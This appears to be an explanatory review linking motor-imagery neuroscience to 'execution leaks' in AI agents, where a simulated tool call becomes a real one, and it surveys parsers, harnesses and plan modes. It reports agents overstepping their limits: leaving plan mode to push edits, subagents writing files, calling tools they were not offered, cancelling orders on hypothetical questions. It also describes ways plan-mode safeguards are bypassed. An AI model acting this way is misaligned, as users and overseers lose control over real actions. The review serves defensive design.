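The tally probably overstates how quiet the muscles are, because some of the 22 studies required participants to keep them quiet or coached them to do so. In one, the brain scan began only if muscle activity was low. In another, when faint activity appeared, the researchers asked participants to concentrate until they could imagine the movement without it. Those studies show that people can keep their muscles quiet while imagining movement, but not that they normally do.

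Most studies used electrodes on the skin, which can miss activity that a needle in the muscle would pick up. Studies that found no muscle activity during imagined movement mostly used simple laboratory movements such as tapping a finger, while those that found some more often used sports skills or lifting. People also differ. Only four of nine showed muscle activity when they imagined moving their fingers, and only six of 15 did when they imagined rising on tiptoe.

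When imagining a movement does activate the muscles, the activity depends on what the person imagines. Imagining lifting a 9 kg dumbbell produced more muscle activity than imagining lifting one half as heavy. But nobody has found the three-part sequence of muscle bursts that accompanies many real movements, so the activity during imagery is not simply a weaker version of the activity during real movement.

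### Where the imagined command stops

In 2020, Persichetti and colleagues scanned the primary motor cortex in enough detail to distinguish its layers. Real finger movements activated both the upper layers, which mostly exchange signals with other parts of the cortex, and the deeper layers, which contain the cells that project to the spinal cord. Imagined movements activated only the upper layers. If this fully explains how the brain holds back imagined movements, the commands for them never leave the cortex.

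Lebon and Neige (2025), in *Superficial layers in M1 and beyond*, doubt it. They point out that cells in the upper layers directly excite the deeper ones, so activity should spread downwards unless something stops it. They also cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation where the brainstem meets the spinal cord produced a larger muscle response while people imagined a contraction. A pulse at that level bypasses the cortex, so the cortex alone can't explain the increase.

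The same experiment used a reflex to test whether imagery sends a weak command to the spinal cord. Stimulating the nerve of an opposing muscle normally makes the reflex smaller. During imagery this reduction disappeared, which suggests that a weak command had reached some easily excited cells in the cord. The ordinary reflex stayed the same size, so the command was apparently too weak to recruit the motor neurons. Guillot and colleagues reviewed earlier studies, in which several groups found no change in spinal reflexes during imagery and others found a clear increase. Guillot and colleagues concluded that the brain does most of the blocking before the command reaches the cord.

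The disagreement matters because it bears on whether imagining a movement vigorously could cause real movement. If the command stops in the cortex, effort shouldn't matter much. If a weak command reaches the spinal cord, only the threshold of the motor neurons prevents movement, and a strong enough effort might push the command past it. The larger leak with the heavier dumbbell fits the second possibility.

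Behavioural evidence suggests that the brain uses both general and more selective inhibition when people imagine moving. Rieger, Dahm and Koch (2016), in *Inhibition in motor imagery*, had people move a hand from one button to another, or only imagine doing so, in mixed sequences. Switching between tasks usually makes people worse, but these people did better at imagining a movement just after a real one than just after another imagined one. Imagining a movement may therefore briefly inhibit the whole motor system. People also did worse when they used the same hand again after an imagined movement, which suggests extra inhibition of that hand.

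How much the brain has to hold back depends on how much of imagery is a motor command. *Shared neural representation between motor execution and kinesthetic imagery* found, and then replicated, a common code for real and imagined finger movements in the hand area of the primary motor cortex, though the patterns for different fingers were more alike in imagery than in real movement. But *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory*, an analysis of many brain-imaging studies, found that imagery has more in common with holding something in mind than with moving. So the brain may be blocking only part of the activity involved in imagining a movement.

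People can stop an action without interrupting the thinking behind it. Guillot and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged whether a word rhymed with another, or belonged to a category, and pressed a key to answer. Sometimes a signal told them not to press. Later memory tests indicated that they had finished the judgement anyway. A planning agent likewise needs a gate that blocks the action but lets the simulation continue, since stopping both would defeat the purpose of simulating.

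### Watching without copying

Some neurons in a monkey's motor areas, called mirror neurons, fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. Some of them send fibres straight to the spinal cord, which makes it harder to explain why they fire when the monkey is only watching.

Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009), in *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, recorded 64 corticospinal neurons, which carry signals from the cortex to the spinal cord, in the premotor cortex of two macaques. About half changed their firing when the monkey watched an experimenter pick up an object between finger and thumb. Surprisingly, 17 of the 64 stopped firing completely while the monkey watched, although they fired when the monkey itself took hold of food.

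The same group then studied the primary motor cortex, which controls the hand more directly. In *M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression*, Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues (2013) recorded 132 output neurons there. When the monkey watched a grasp, 38 of them fired more and 27 fired less or stopped, while electrodes in the arm and hand muscles detected no activity. The neurons that fired more during watching were only half as active then as when the monkey itself grasped. In *Corticospinal mirror neurons*, Kraskov, Philipp and colleagues (2014) report similar results from three monkeys, with mirror-like behaviour in more than half of the output neurons tested in each area.

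The monkey's hand may stay still because some neurons send the spinal cord a weaker command while others fall silent, leaving too little total input to move it. Kraskov and colleagues speculated that the silent neurons help to prevent movement, but the recordings can't settle this. To test it, someone would have to keep those neurons firing while the monkey watched and see whether its hand moved.

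The difference between premotor and primary motor cortex is also consistent with a gate somewhere between planning and output. *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex* (Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov, 2020) found that premotor neurons, as a population, represented a grasp similarly whether the monkey was making it or watching it. The population in primary motor cortex did not, even though many of its neurons were active during watching.

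Studies cited in *Observing Without Acting* found that magnetic stimulation produces larger muscle responses in people while they watch an action. Direct recordings suggest a smaller effect. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues recorded from two people with paralysed limbs who either intended hand actions or watched them. The motor cortex responded strongly to intended actions, but this activity overlapped only weakly with its activity during watching. The parietal cortex, further back, represented intended and observed actions in a shared form.

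### A patient whose hands did what he imagined

*The man who executed "imagined" movements* (Schwoebel, Boronat and Coslett, 2002) describes a patient, CW, who had damage to both parietal lobes. When asked to imagine hand movements, he made them without being aware of it.

CW's case is the kind of execution leak that is hardest for the agent to notice. He thought he was only imagining, so he had no reason to expect any sensation from his hands. Schwoebel and colleagues suggest that he either paid no attention to the sensations or attributed them to something else. The shopping agent makes much the same mistake if it treats the shop's real reply as a prediction. Anyone watching CW's hands could see the problem, but asking him whether he had moved would not have revealed it.

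CW's left hand moved more accurately when he was supposed to be only imagining the movements than when he made them on purpose. His right hand showed no such advantage. Schwoebel and colleagues explain this with a forward model, which predicts the sensory results of a motor command, much as a world model predicts how an agent's actions will change its surroundings. CW could still imagine left-hand movements well, so they think his forward model for that hand was intact. Deliberate movement may also require the brain to keep correcting its estimate of where the hand is by comparing predictions with sensations, and they propose that the damage had impaired this step. If an agent's rollouts are accurate, the simulated actions it carries out by mistake could similarly be well chosen and competently executed, which would make them look intentional.

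It isn't clear why damage to the parietal lobes should cause imagined movements to be carried out. Guillot and colleagues mention evidence from magnetic stimulation that the lower part of the parietal lobe may inhibit the motor cortex during imagery, so CW may have lost some of that inhibition. But he is only one patient, and his lesions affected several abilities at once.

### Implants that can pick up private speech

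A speech implant records activity from the motor cortex of a person who can no longer speak clearly, and a computer turns that activity into words. The brainstem, spinal cord and muscles cannot block a sentence, because the electrodes record the activity before it reaches them. Users normally try to speak, which researchers call attempted speech. If the implant also decodes inner speech, the computer could say aloud something the user only thought.

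In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested this in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys motor neurons, and one had had a brainstem stroke. Three of the four could still make sounds, though strangers couldn't understand them, and the other could move only his eyes.

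Participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, read them silently and heard them spoken. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. In one participant, the decoder was right 97.9% of the time for attempted speech and 72.6% for inner speech. In another, it did better with words she heard (92.1%) than with words she tried to say (80.0%).

Kunz and colleagues considered two explanations for why inner speech normally stays silent. It might occupy a null space, as preparation for a reach seems to, or it might be a weaker version of attempted speech that stays below a threshold. The recordings favoured the second explanation. Each word produced a similar pattern whether it was attempted or imagined, but the imagined patterns were smaller, about half the size in one participant. In the two-neuron example, attempting a word might change the firing rates by (4, 2) and imagining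 it by (2, 1). Both would raise the muscle's input, by 6 and 3 respectively, so something further along, such as a threshold or a separate gate, has to stop the smaller signal.

A computer can decode the smaller pattern well enough to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50 words, three participants used inner speech to produce whole sentences in real time, with 14% to 33% of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, two of them had error rates of 26% to 54%. Participants preferred this to attempted speech because it took less effort. But a decoder that Kunz and colleagues trained only on attempted speech also picked up inner speech better than chance in all three participants. An implant could therefore read thoughts to some extent even if its designers never meant it to.

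The researchers then looked for inner speech they hadn't asked for. Two participants counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen, without being told to count in words, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as the count went on. In another test, the same two thought about verbal prompts, such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced an average of 22.3 words per prompt for one and 9.3 for the other, compared with 5.8 and 4.6 when they were asked to clear their minds. Most of the output was gibberish, and nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from a person's free thought in this way.

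### Two ways to keep inner speech private

Attempted and inner speech differ in one way that a decoder can use. When Kunz and colleagues mixed the two at random, they found that average activity shifted in a consistent direction whenever a participant was trying to speak. They call this the motor-intent dimension. To calculate it, they averaged the activity over all seven words in each condition and took the direction from the inner-speech average, *c*ᵢ, to the attempted-speech average, *c*ₐ:

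*v* = (*c*ₐ − *c*ᵢ) / ‖*c*ₐ − *c*ᵢ‖.

They could then remove this signal from any recording *x* by subtracting the part that lies along *v*, which leaves *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*. With the signal removed, a decoder identified the words about as well as before but was much worse at telling whether the participant had attempted or imagined them. So some of the motor cortex's information about whether a person means to speak is separate from its information about what they would say. The signal was present even in the man who could move only his eyes, so it doesn't depend on a visible attempt at speech.

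Such a signal would be more useful than the strength of brain activity alone. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people in a scanner to repeat syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly. Activity in areas involved in speaking rose with the loudness they imagined. A decoder that treated every strong signal as attempted speech would therefore be more likely to voice imagined speech when the person imagined it as loud.

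Kunz and colleagues trained a speech-implant decoder to respond to attempted speech and ignore inner speech. In the training data, they labelled attempted sentences with their sounds and imagined ones as silence. The decoder handled attempted speech about as well as one trained in the usual way, and it produced no output during nearly all of the inner speech. They tested it only on recordings, so its performance in live use has not been shown. An earlier implant was also good at staying silent when its user wasn't trying to speak, without any such training.

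That training can't help someone who wants to communicate by inner speech, because the decoder would learn to ignore the speech it is meant to read. For these users, the researchers added a lock that suppressed all output until the computer detected an imagined keyword. They chose "chittychittybangbang" because it has a complex sound and rarely comes up in ordinary thought. One participant tried the lock live with 40 sentences, imagining each once with the keyword and once without, and it worked correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

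The lock worked much better than the decoding behind it, which still got 43% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. But 80 trials are too few to show how often it would open by accident in daily life. Only 40 of them lacked the keyword, so even if the lock stayed shut in all 40, the true rate of accidental unlocking could be as high as about 7% per sentence, and people think many sentences a day. The participant was also imagining sentences on cue, which is easier to control than spontaneous thought.

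A user might also open the lock by accident just by remembering the keyword, because the keyword is itself inner speech. An AI agent could likewise open its gate by accident if the gate responded to a particular phrase in the agent's output, because a rollout that simulated the decision to commit might contain that phrase.

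## Tracing the paths from a simulated action to a real tool call

REM atonia can block every movement command at the motor neurons, but an AI agent may have no single point where every simulated action can be blocked. A simulated action can become a real one through the planning code, the parser that reads the model's text, a table of functions, or a note the agent saved earlier, and different people may have written each of these. Preventing execution leaks therefore starts with tracing every route from a simulated action to a real effect.

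### Planners with a separate learned network

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a video game by having it practise inside a neural network's imitation of the game, then had it play the real one. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) used its learned network during play, running 800 simulations before each real move in chess or Go. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play and from practice inside its own world model, without practising in the game.

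In these systems, the planner sends imagined actions only to the learned network. An imagined action can reach the real environment only if the components are connected incorrectly, for example if a programmer gives the planner the real environment instead of the network.

That mistake is easy to make when the model and the environment have the same interface. A planner might call `env.step(action)` and get back the next observation, whether `env` is a simulator or a robot. If `env` is the robot, the robot will carry out every candidate action, including those the planner would have rejected. A planner that expects compressed numbers would probably crash when it received a camera image, but the robot would already have made its first move.

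Some harnesses deliberately send candidate actions to both the world model and the real environment. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that imitate Atari games, and used them as world models. At each planning step, their harness takes a snapshot of the real game, tries each candidate action for 8 or 16 frames in both the imitation and the real game, and checks whether the player ends up in the same spot. The check is useful because in one game the imitation got the position right for only 48.7% of the actions the agent chose. It is also safe because a game emulator can go back to the snapshot, which an online shop can't do. If someone adapted such a harness for the kettle customer and left the accuracy check on, the shop would receive a real cancellation whenever the agent considered one.

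### One call, two possible receivers

WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early agent that used a language model as its world model. It prompted the model to describe what would happen after each candidate click on a website, then made the most promising click.

Ganapavarapu and Patel's agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Simulation and execution run in separate loops, but the calls in the winning plan pass unchanged from the simulation loop to the execution loop.

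Separate loops make it harder to send a call to the wrong place, but a programmer may prefer to write the code once and choose the receiver inside it. For the kettle shop, that could look like this:

```
def send(call, mode):
    receiver = world_model if mode == "simulate" else shop
    return receiver.run(call)
```

The line that sets `receiver` determines whether the cancellation is simulated or real. If another part of the program sets the mode to "simulated" instead of "simulate", for example, the comparison fails and the call goes to the shop. If the line instead sent calls to the shop only when the mode was exactly "real", the same mistake would not cancel the order, but the agent might report a simulated cancellation as a real one.

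Running several simulations at once adds another risk. Ganapavarapu and Patel's simulating function is asynchronous, so a program can start one simulation before the previous one has finished. If all the simulations shared a single `mode` variable, the first plan to commit would switch it to "real" while the others were still running. Error handling could also cause a leak if the code calls the shop whenever the world model is slow to answer. These are faults to look for when reviewing code, and none comes from a reported incident.

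Ganapavarapu and Patel leave tools that write or destroy data to future work, so their experiments don't measure how much damage an execution leak would do. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the actions, the agent without a simulator explored on live tools and made about 30 real calls per task, while the agents with world models made between one and eight. Giving up simulation would rule out execution leaks, but it could mean many more real calls made without any attempt to predict their results.

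Some agents deliberately take real actions before they have settled on a plan, as the shopping agent does when it looks up a price. In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a household agent that plans inside a set of Python functions written by a language model. Before it can plan, the agent has to find the objects it needs, so it walks between rooms and opens containers in the actual environment. Anyone tracing leaks in such an agent has to know which early actions the designer intended.

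Building a world model can also involve real tool calls. *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) describes a world model that predicts a tool's reply, risk of failure and speed without calling the tool. To collect training data, however, the researchers' software had to call tools in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. If a sandbox like this held a working shop password, the training calls could place or cancel orders before the finished agent had planned anything.

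### How software finds a tool call in a stream of text

An agent that reasons, simulates and acts in one stream of text depends on a parser to separate the three. The parser is usually part of the inference server, the software that runs the model and returns its output. vLLM and llama.cpp are widely used open-source inference servers.

Suppose the shopping agent runs on a Qwen3 model. To cancel an order, the model writes an opening tag, the function name, the order number inside its own pair of tags, and a closing tag. vLLM's parser detects this pattern, converts the order number into a standard data format and puts the request in a field for tool calls. The harness then runs whatever is in that field. The model's reasoning goes in a different field, and the answer for the customer goes in a third, called content.

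Now suppose the agent, while still reasoning, writes out a complete cancellation request to work out what cancelling would involve. The parser's rule for calls inside reasoning determines whether the shop receives the request, and inference servers have used opposite rules.

The cautious rule is to ignore any tool call written inside the model's reasoning. According to vLLM's documentation page *reasoning outputs*, the server looks for tool calls only in the content field. A 2025 update fixed llama.cpp's *server* so that tool calling could start only after the model had finished its reasoning.

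This rule caused trouble when models began to write apparently intended tool calls before closing their reasoning. The server treated these calls as part of the reasoning, so it never ran them. A vLLM contributor, ZenoAFfectionate (2026), reported the problem with Qwen3.5 in *Fix Qwen3 reasoning tool calls embedded inside think*. In *reasoning*, another contributor, jatseng-ai, reported it with GLM-5.1 once the prompt grew beyond about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. One company that planned to use Qwen3.5 complained that its agents failed at random.

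ZenoAFfectionate proposed moving any valid call from the reasoning into the content, where the tool parser would find it. A user who tried the patch on a related model saw the share of clean runs rise from about 20% to 40%, though in only 20 trials. The proposal was still open in late May 2026.

vLLM adopted a simpler rule for these models, and its current parser still uses it: the tag that opens a tool call also ends the reasoning. SGLang's *separate reasoning*, the documentation of another inference server, gives the same rule for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash. LM Studio's *thinkingToolCallParser.ts*, a file from a third-party plug-in, goes further. It searches the accumulated reasoning for tool calls so that the plug-in can run them once the reasoning has closed.

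These changes make sense if the call was meant to run. When the model's output stops right after a request, it was probably waiting for a reply. The case is weaker when the model writes a request and keeps thinking, because an agent that was only imagining a cancellation could produce the same text. The tags show where a call begins and ends, but not why the model wrote it. None of these reports describes an imagined call that ran, so they show only that it could happen.

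An earlier version of vLLM's rule also seems to have treated the same output differently depending on whether the server streamed it. If the server returned the output all at once, the code first looked for the tag that closes the reasoning and treated everything before it as thought, including any tool call. If the server streamed the output piece by piece, the code couldn't look ahead, so it ended the reasoning at the first tool call. The code implies that an imagined cancellation followed by more thinking would have stayed inert without streaming but become a real call with it. A designer who tested the agent without streaming and then turned streaming on for customers would have missed the problem.

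A parser can be stricter about what counts as a complete call. vllm-mlx's *harmony tool parser*, which reads a format developed by OpenAI, treats text as a call only if it has an explicit end-of-call mark. This protects the shop from a request that breaks off halfway, but not from one the agent wrote out in full while thinking.

### Calls that the parser misses

Parsers can also miss tool calls that the model intended to make. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of the model Kimi K2 in which an early setup parsed only 218 of more than 1,200 potential tool calls. LocalAI's *Interleaved Thinking with Tool Calls* warns of a llama.cpp fault that leaves some Qwen calls in the reasoning field. It calls this a "leak", although the calls do not take effect.

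A tool call that the parser misses can make an agent look more restrained than it is. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) found that a mismatched parser can return a normal reply with an empty list of tool calls, as it would if the model had made none. With one family of coding models, the standard parser found no calls. After the researchers changed the parser and the matching prompt template, the server could read 196 of 200.

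A faulty parser can hide leaks from a test. Suppose an agent writes cancellation requests when it should only be simulating, and the parser drops them all, so the test finds no leaks. Months later, someone updates the inference server to fix the agent's unreliable tool use, and the same requests start reaching the shop. Anyone testing for leaks should therefore check the model's raw text as well as the parsed calls, and repeat the check whenever the parser changes.

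### Calls that change after parsing

Even a correctly parsed call may not arrive as the model wrote it. A harness often wraps the command in another command and passes the result to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Each layer has its own rules for quotation marks and backslashes.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls and found that, in production, the path to the shell changed 10% of the calls exposed to this kind of change. Sometimes the shell reported an error, but when one widely used harness merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. All ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call, as did ten of the 22 MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to particular tools. On Windows, for example, a server asked to write to a file called `a:b` would instead write to a hidden part of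 a file called `a`.

These faults occur in real actions, not simulated ones, but they matter for leaks because a harness may inspect a command, classify it as a look-up or a rehearsal, and pass it on. If a later layer changes the command, the one that runs differs from the one the harness approved. The trace therefore has to continue to the last program that handles the call.

### Tools that the harness never offered

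A designer can take `cancel_order` off the agent's list of allowed tools until the customer says "go ahead", but this makes planning safe only if the harness enforces the list.

In *The unauthorized tool call problem*, Czapla (2026) describes how Claude 4.5, which he was using in a coding environment, called `add_msg`, a function he hadn't given it. The function existed elsewhere in his session, so the call worked and created a new note. The model provider's interface had passed on the name the model wrote, and the harness had looked it up among all the functions in the session instead of only those offered to the model.

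Czapla then reproduced the problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. He offered it only a tool for reading web pages, but when he told it that it could also use `read_secret` and asked it to do so, it made the call. His company's library now blocks such calls, so he had to turn that check off for the demonstration. He also connected Claude Sonnet to GitHub with access only to a function that lists reported issues, but the model called a different function and got his email address.

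The failure is rare and hard to test for. Czapla says models refuse almost every time. Opus refused when he added an exclamation mark to one message, but it called the function again when he kept the exclamation mark and changed the name of a software module in the message. A designer who tried only a few prompts could easily conclude that the list was secure.

His tests of Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok matter more for agents that plan. He gave these models a made-up history in which an earlier call to `add_msg` had succeeded, then asked for another message. They tried to call the function even though it wasn't available. A rollout kept in the agent's conversation looks much like that history, because it contains a call to `cancel_order` followed by a believable reply from the shop. Simulating an action could therefore make the agent more likely to request it later, even after the designer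 has removed the tool. Nobody has shown this with actual rollouts, but the possibility is a good reason for the harness to check the name of every tool the agent requests.

The check is one line of code that rejects any call whose name isn't on the current list. OpenAI instead uses structured decoding, which restricts the model's output to valid calls to the tools on offer. This restriction can turn an attempt at an unavailable call into a different, real one. In Czapla's test, GPT-5.2 couldn't call `add_msg`, so it repeatedly opened an example web page until it ran out of permitted calls. If the only tool left charged the customer's card, rejecting the call would be much safer.

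### Hypotheticals that the agent reads as orders

An agent can mistake a question about the cost of cancelling, like the kettle customer's, for an instruction to cancel. In *The failed Tool Call when Simulating a Customer Conversation Across Three LLMs*, Qadir ran the same customer conversation with three sizes of GPT-5.4. The customer asked what it would cost to cancel the current order and buy something else. The full-sized model answered the question, but GPT-5.4 mini kept cancelling the order, and nano, the smallest model, sometimes did too.

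This is weak evidence about how often agents make the mistake, because Qadir's post doesn't give the number of runs and OpenAI has since released newer models. But the failure is easy to believe, because the question contains everything a cancellation needs. A single-message test might also miss the smaller models' mistake, since in Qadir's example the order came from earlier in the conversation.

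If mini misread the question as an order, this was not an execution leak, because mini was not simulating the cancellation. Even a perfect switch between the world model and the shop would have sent the call to the shop, because mini had treated the question as permission to cancel. To prevent the mistake, either the model must interpret the question correctly or the harness must ask the customer to confirm before it cancels anything.

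The mistake could even look like efficiency in cost figures. Mini made about 8 to 12 tool calls per conversation, compared with 21 to 28 for the full-sized model, partly because it relied on what it remembered instead of looking things up again.

### Plans that wait in memory

A simulated action can also take effect long after the simulation ends. Suppose the shopping agent tells the customer that switching kettles would cost £17, and saves a note: "Cancel grey kettle, buy steel one, £17." A week later the customer returns and says, "Please finish what we started." The agent finds the note, reads it as an unfinished task and cancels the order. By then the grey kettle may already have been delivered.

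The error happened between planning and acting, when the word "if" was dropped from the note. Nothing went wrong during planning, since the simulated call went only to the world model and not to the shop. When the agent later cancels, it is supposed to be acting, so a check on its current mode will let the call through.

The same thing can happen within one long conversation. Harnesses often shorten old messages to save space, and a summary can turn "cancelling would cost £17" into "cancel for £17". Some software, such as LocalAI, also returns the model's earlier reasoning to it so that it can continue from there, which means an abandoned plan may still be in the context several tool calls later. A second agent that takes over the task may see the plan but not the question that prompted it.

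Agents must be able to execute stored plans, as Ganapavarapu and Patel's do. The danger comes from saving a plan's tool calls without recording whether anyone approved them. This route follows from how agents store and reuse text, and there are no figures for how often it causes harm.

### How small risks add up

A planning agent makes many more simulated calls than real ones, so even if each simulated call is unlikely to leak, a leak can become likely over a long task. Suppose a customer asks the shopping agent to equip a whole kitchen, which takes 50 decisions. For each decision, the agent compares three options and simulates four tool calls per option, for a total of 3 × 4 × 50 = 600 simulated calls.

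If each call has the same probability *p* of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in *N* calls is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With one leak per 1,000 calls, *p* is 0.001 and the chance of at least one leak in 600 calls is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. To bring that chance below 1%, the agent could leak no more than about once in 60,000 calls. The rate of one in 1,000 is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real one. But 600 calls is a modest number, as MuZero ran more simulations than that before a single move in chess.

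Many leaked calls would be harmless because they would only look something up. If only 60 of the 600 calls would change anything at the shop, the chance of leaking at least one of those 60 falls to about 6%.

The assumption that leaks are independent matters even more. A misspelt mode setting leaks every call in any task that uses it. Suppose that one kitchen in 1,000 has such a fault and the rest have none. The average is still one leak per 1,000 simulated calls, but one customer has 600 leaks and the other 999 have none. A parser that occasionally picks up a stray request in the agent's reasoning could leak at the same average rate, but it would spread the leaks much more evenly, causing many small errors instead of a few disasters.

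## Choosing where to block simulated actions

After tracing the routes by which a simulated cancellation could reach the shop, the designer decides where to block them. The model's instructions can forbid the call. The harness can remove the cancellation tool during planning, or inspect each call and refuse any that would change something. The designer can also run the planner in a separate process that has no password for the shop, or run the simulation on a predictor that cannot act.

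These gates differ most in how they fail. A gate fails open if a fault lets actions through, and fails closed if a fault blocks them. The table lists the five gates from weakest to strongest.

| Gate | Cost | What defeats it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | A little space in the prompt | Long conversations, contrary requests, a model that ignores them | Open |
| A shorter list of tools during planning | The planner loses useful tools, above all the shell | Risky tools left on the list, calls to unlisted tools, subagents with their own lists | Open, unless the harness rejects unlisted calls |
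| A dispatcher that refuses calls with effects | Someone has to label every tool | Wrong labels, shell commands, reads that have effects | Open or closed, depending on the default |
| A separate process with no credentials or network | Live look-ups need a route of their own | Passwords left inside, a look-up route that is too wide | Mostly closed |
| A predictor without tools or goals | Another system has to do the acting | Software that turns its answers into actions | Closed, until someone connects it to such software |

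Most of the evidence comes from plan mode, where a coding agent should investigate and propose changes but make none. Companies have built it in several of these ways, and users have reported what went wrong. The evidence is indirect because the gate in plan mode has to stop both simulated edits and edits the agent has decided to make, and a user who finds an unwanted edit can rarely tell which kind it was.

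### Telling the model not to act

When a user turns on plan mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness adds a reminder that the model "MUST NOT make any edits". According to *Plan Mode*, an analysis of the program's code, the reminder takes up about 500 tokens, or about 20 after the harness has condensed the conversation. The reminder is useful even if the harness also refuses edits, since a model that follows it doesn't waste calls requesting them. But if the reminder is the only safeguard, the harness will make any edit the model requests.

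Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, seems to have relied partly on this kind of gate. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, Pineiro reported that the agent in a March 2026 version had implemented a feature while he was still planning it. Cursor's staff called this a known issue. They advised him to start a new chat, because the restriction was more reliable there, and to phrase his requests as changes to the plan. A check in software would not depend on the length of the chat or the wording of his requests. The staff later told him that an update had fixed the problem.

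A user of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, described a more damaging case. In plan mode, the user asked the agent to check whether a program's logs were reaching the service that stored them, and to say what needed doing. The agent found a real bug, left plan mode without asking and edited the source code. The change reached the project's main branch before the user noticed. The edit was correct, and this was probably overreach rather than an execution leak. But because the agent could leave plan mode without the user's approval, a leaked edit could have gone through the same way.

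Instructions can also disappear. Anthropic warns that if a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the harness may lose that message when it condenses a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness stores separately from the conversation and checks on every call.

These reports don't show how often plan mode fails, because users write them when it fails and don't count the sessions in which it worked.

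### Whether Claude Code enforces plan mode

People who have examined Claude Code disagree about whether anything beyond the prompt reminder enforces plan mode. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, expected the file-editing tools to become read-only but found them still available, and he saw no enforcement beyond the prompt. eyesofish, in *Claude Code's plan mode is prompt engineering, not hard enforcement*, reached the same conclusion from the source code, then told the agent in plan mode to forget the rule and add "Hello World!" to a file, which it did immediately. According to *Plan Mode*, however, the harness refuses any tool not marked read-only, whatever the model requests.

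According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where "bypass permissions", a mode that skips nearly all checks, is available. In those sessions, only the instruction not to make changes remains, and any edit or shell command the agent attempts while planning will usually run without a prompt. The user doesn't have to switch bypass on for this to happen, because starting the session with an option that adds it to the menu is enough.

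That exception probably explains the prompt-only findings. Ronacher habitually gives the agent every permission. The menu eyesofish describes includes bypass, which Claude Code shows only in sessions where it is available. The "Hello World!" test also supports this explanation. According to eyesofish, the harness treats edits in plan mode exactly as it does in default mode, where it asks the user before performing an unfamiliar operation. The edit in the test ran immediately, which suggests that something had turned off those permission requests.

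The answer also depends on the version of Claude Code. *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that until July 2026 plan mode could run shell commands that changed files, such as `touch` and `rm`, without asking. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed the exception for every session with bypass available. By November the exception no longer covered automated runs or the chat panel in the VS Code editor. Anyone relying on plan mode should check the version and how the session started.

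### Taking the tools away

A harness can remove risky tools from the model's list during planning. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a coding assistant that does this. In plan mode its agent can read and search files, but it can't edit them or use the terminal.

However, Continue's plan mode leaves every MCP tool available. If the kettle shop offered its tools through MCP, the agent could still call `cancel_order` even though it couldn't edit a text file, because a list made to prevent one kind of harm can miss another.

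The main drawback of removing tools is losing the shell, which a coding agent needs to run the tests that would show whether its plan is sound. In August 2026, Anthropic added a `--restricted` option to Claude Code that removes the built-in tools for running commands and fetching web pages, and limits the file tools to the working directory (Anthropic, 2026). This option suits an agent that only has to read and comment on a project.

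A shorter tool list works only if the harness rejects calls to unlisted tools, and Czapla's tests showed that some harnesses don't. According to Anthropic, the `allowed_tools` setting in its toolkit for building agents approves the listed tools in advance but leaves the others available. The name can mislead designers into treating the setting as a complete list of what the agent may use. In bypass mode, an agent whose list contains only `Read` can still write files and run shell commands. A designer who wants to hide a tool has to name it in `disallowed_tools`.

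Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task, may have their own lists. In *Critical Bug*, Johnson describes a Claude Code session from August 2025 in which plan mode stopped the main agent from writing files. The main agent then asked a documentation subagent to create a roadmap document, and the subagent wrote the file to the user's desktop without warning while plan mode was still on. The subagent had apparently started without the main session's restrictions.

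Anthropic has since changed this. When the main session is in plan mode, a subagent now stays in plan mode too, even if its own definition lets it accept edits. Any other agent that can delegate work needs the same rule, because a subagent that hasn't been told about the simulation might carry out a simulated action for real.

### The effect gate

A design proposal from April 2026 puts a gate in the dispatcher, the part of the harness that receives each parsed call and sends it to a tool. The gate is explicitly modelled on REM atonia, the muscle paralysis that occurs during REM sleep. The proposal is meant for agents that reorganise their memory and replay past events between tasks. Such an agent has two modes, awake and dream. Its operations are either "pure", involving only the agent's own data or harmless look-ups, or "effectful", changing something outside the agent.

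For the kettle shop, the proposal's dispatch rule would look roughly like this:

```
def dispatch(call, mode):
    if mode == "dream" and effect_class(call) == "effectful":
        if stand_in.can_simulate(call):
            return stand_in.simulate(call)
        return "skipped: dream mode"
    return call.run()
```

In dream mode, a cancellation goes to a stand-in, which could be a world model or a recording of an earlier reply. If no stand-in can handle it, the harness skips the call and reports the skip. Everything else runs as usual, so the agent needs only one version of its planning code. A tool's author can't switch the gate off from inside the tool, and neither can the model by arguing that a particular cancellation is harmless.

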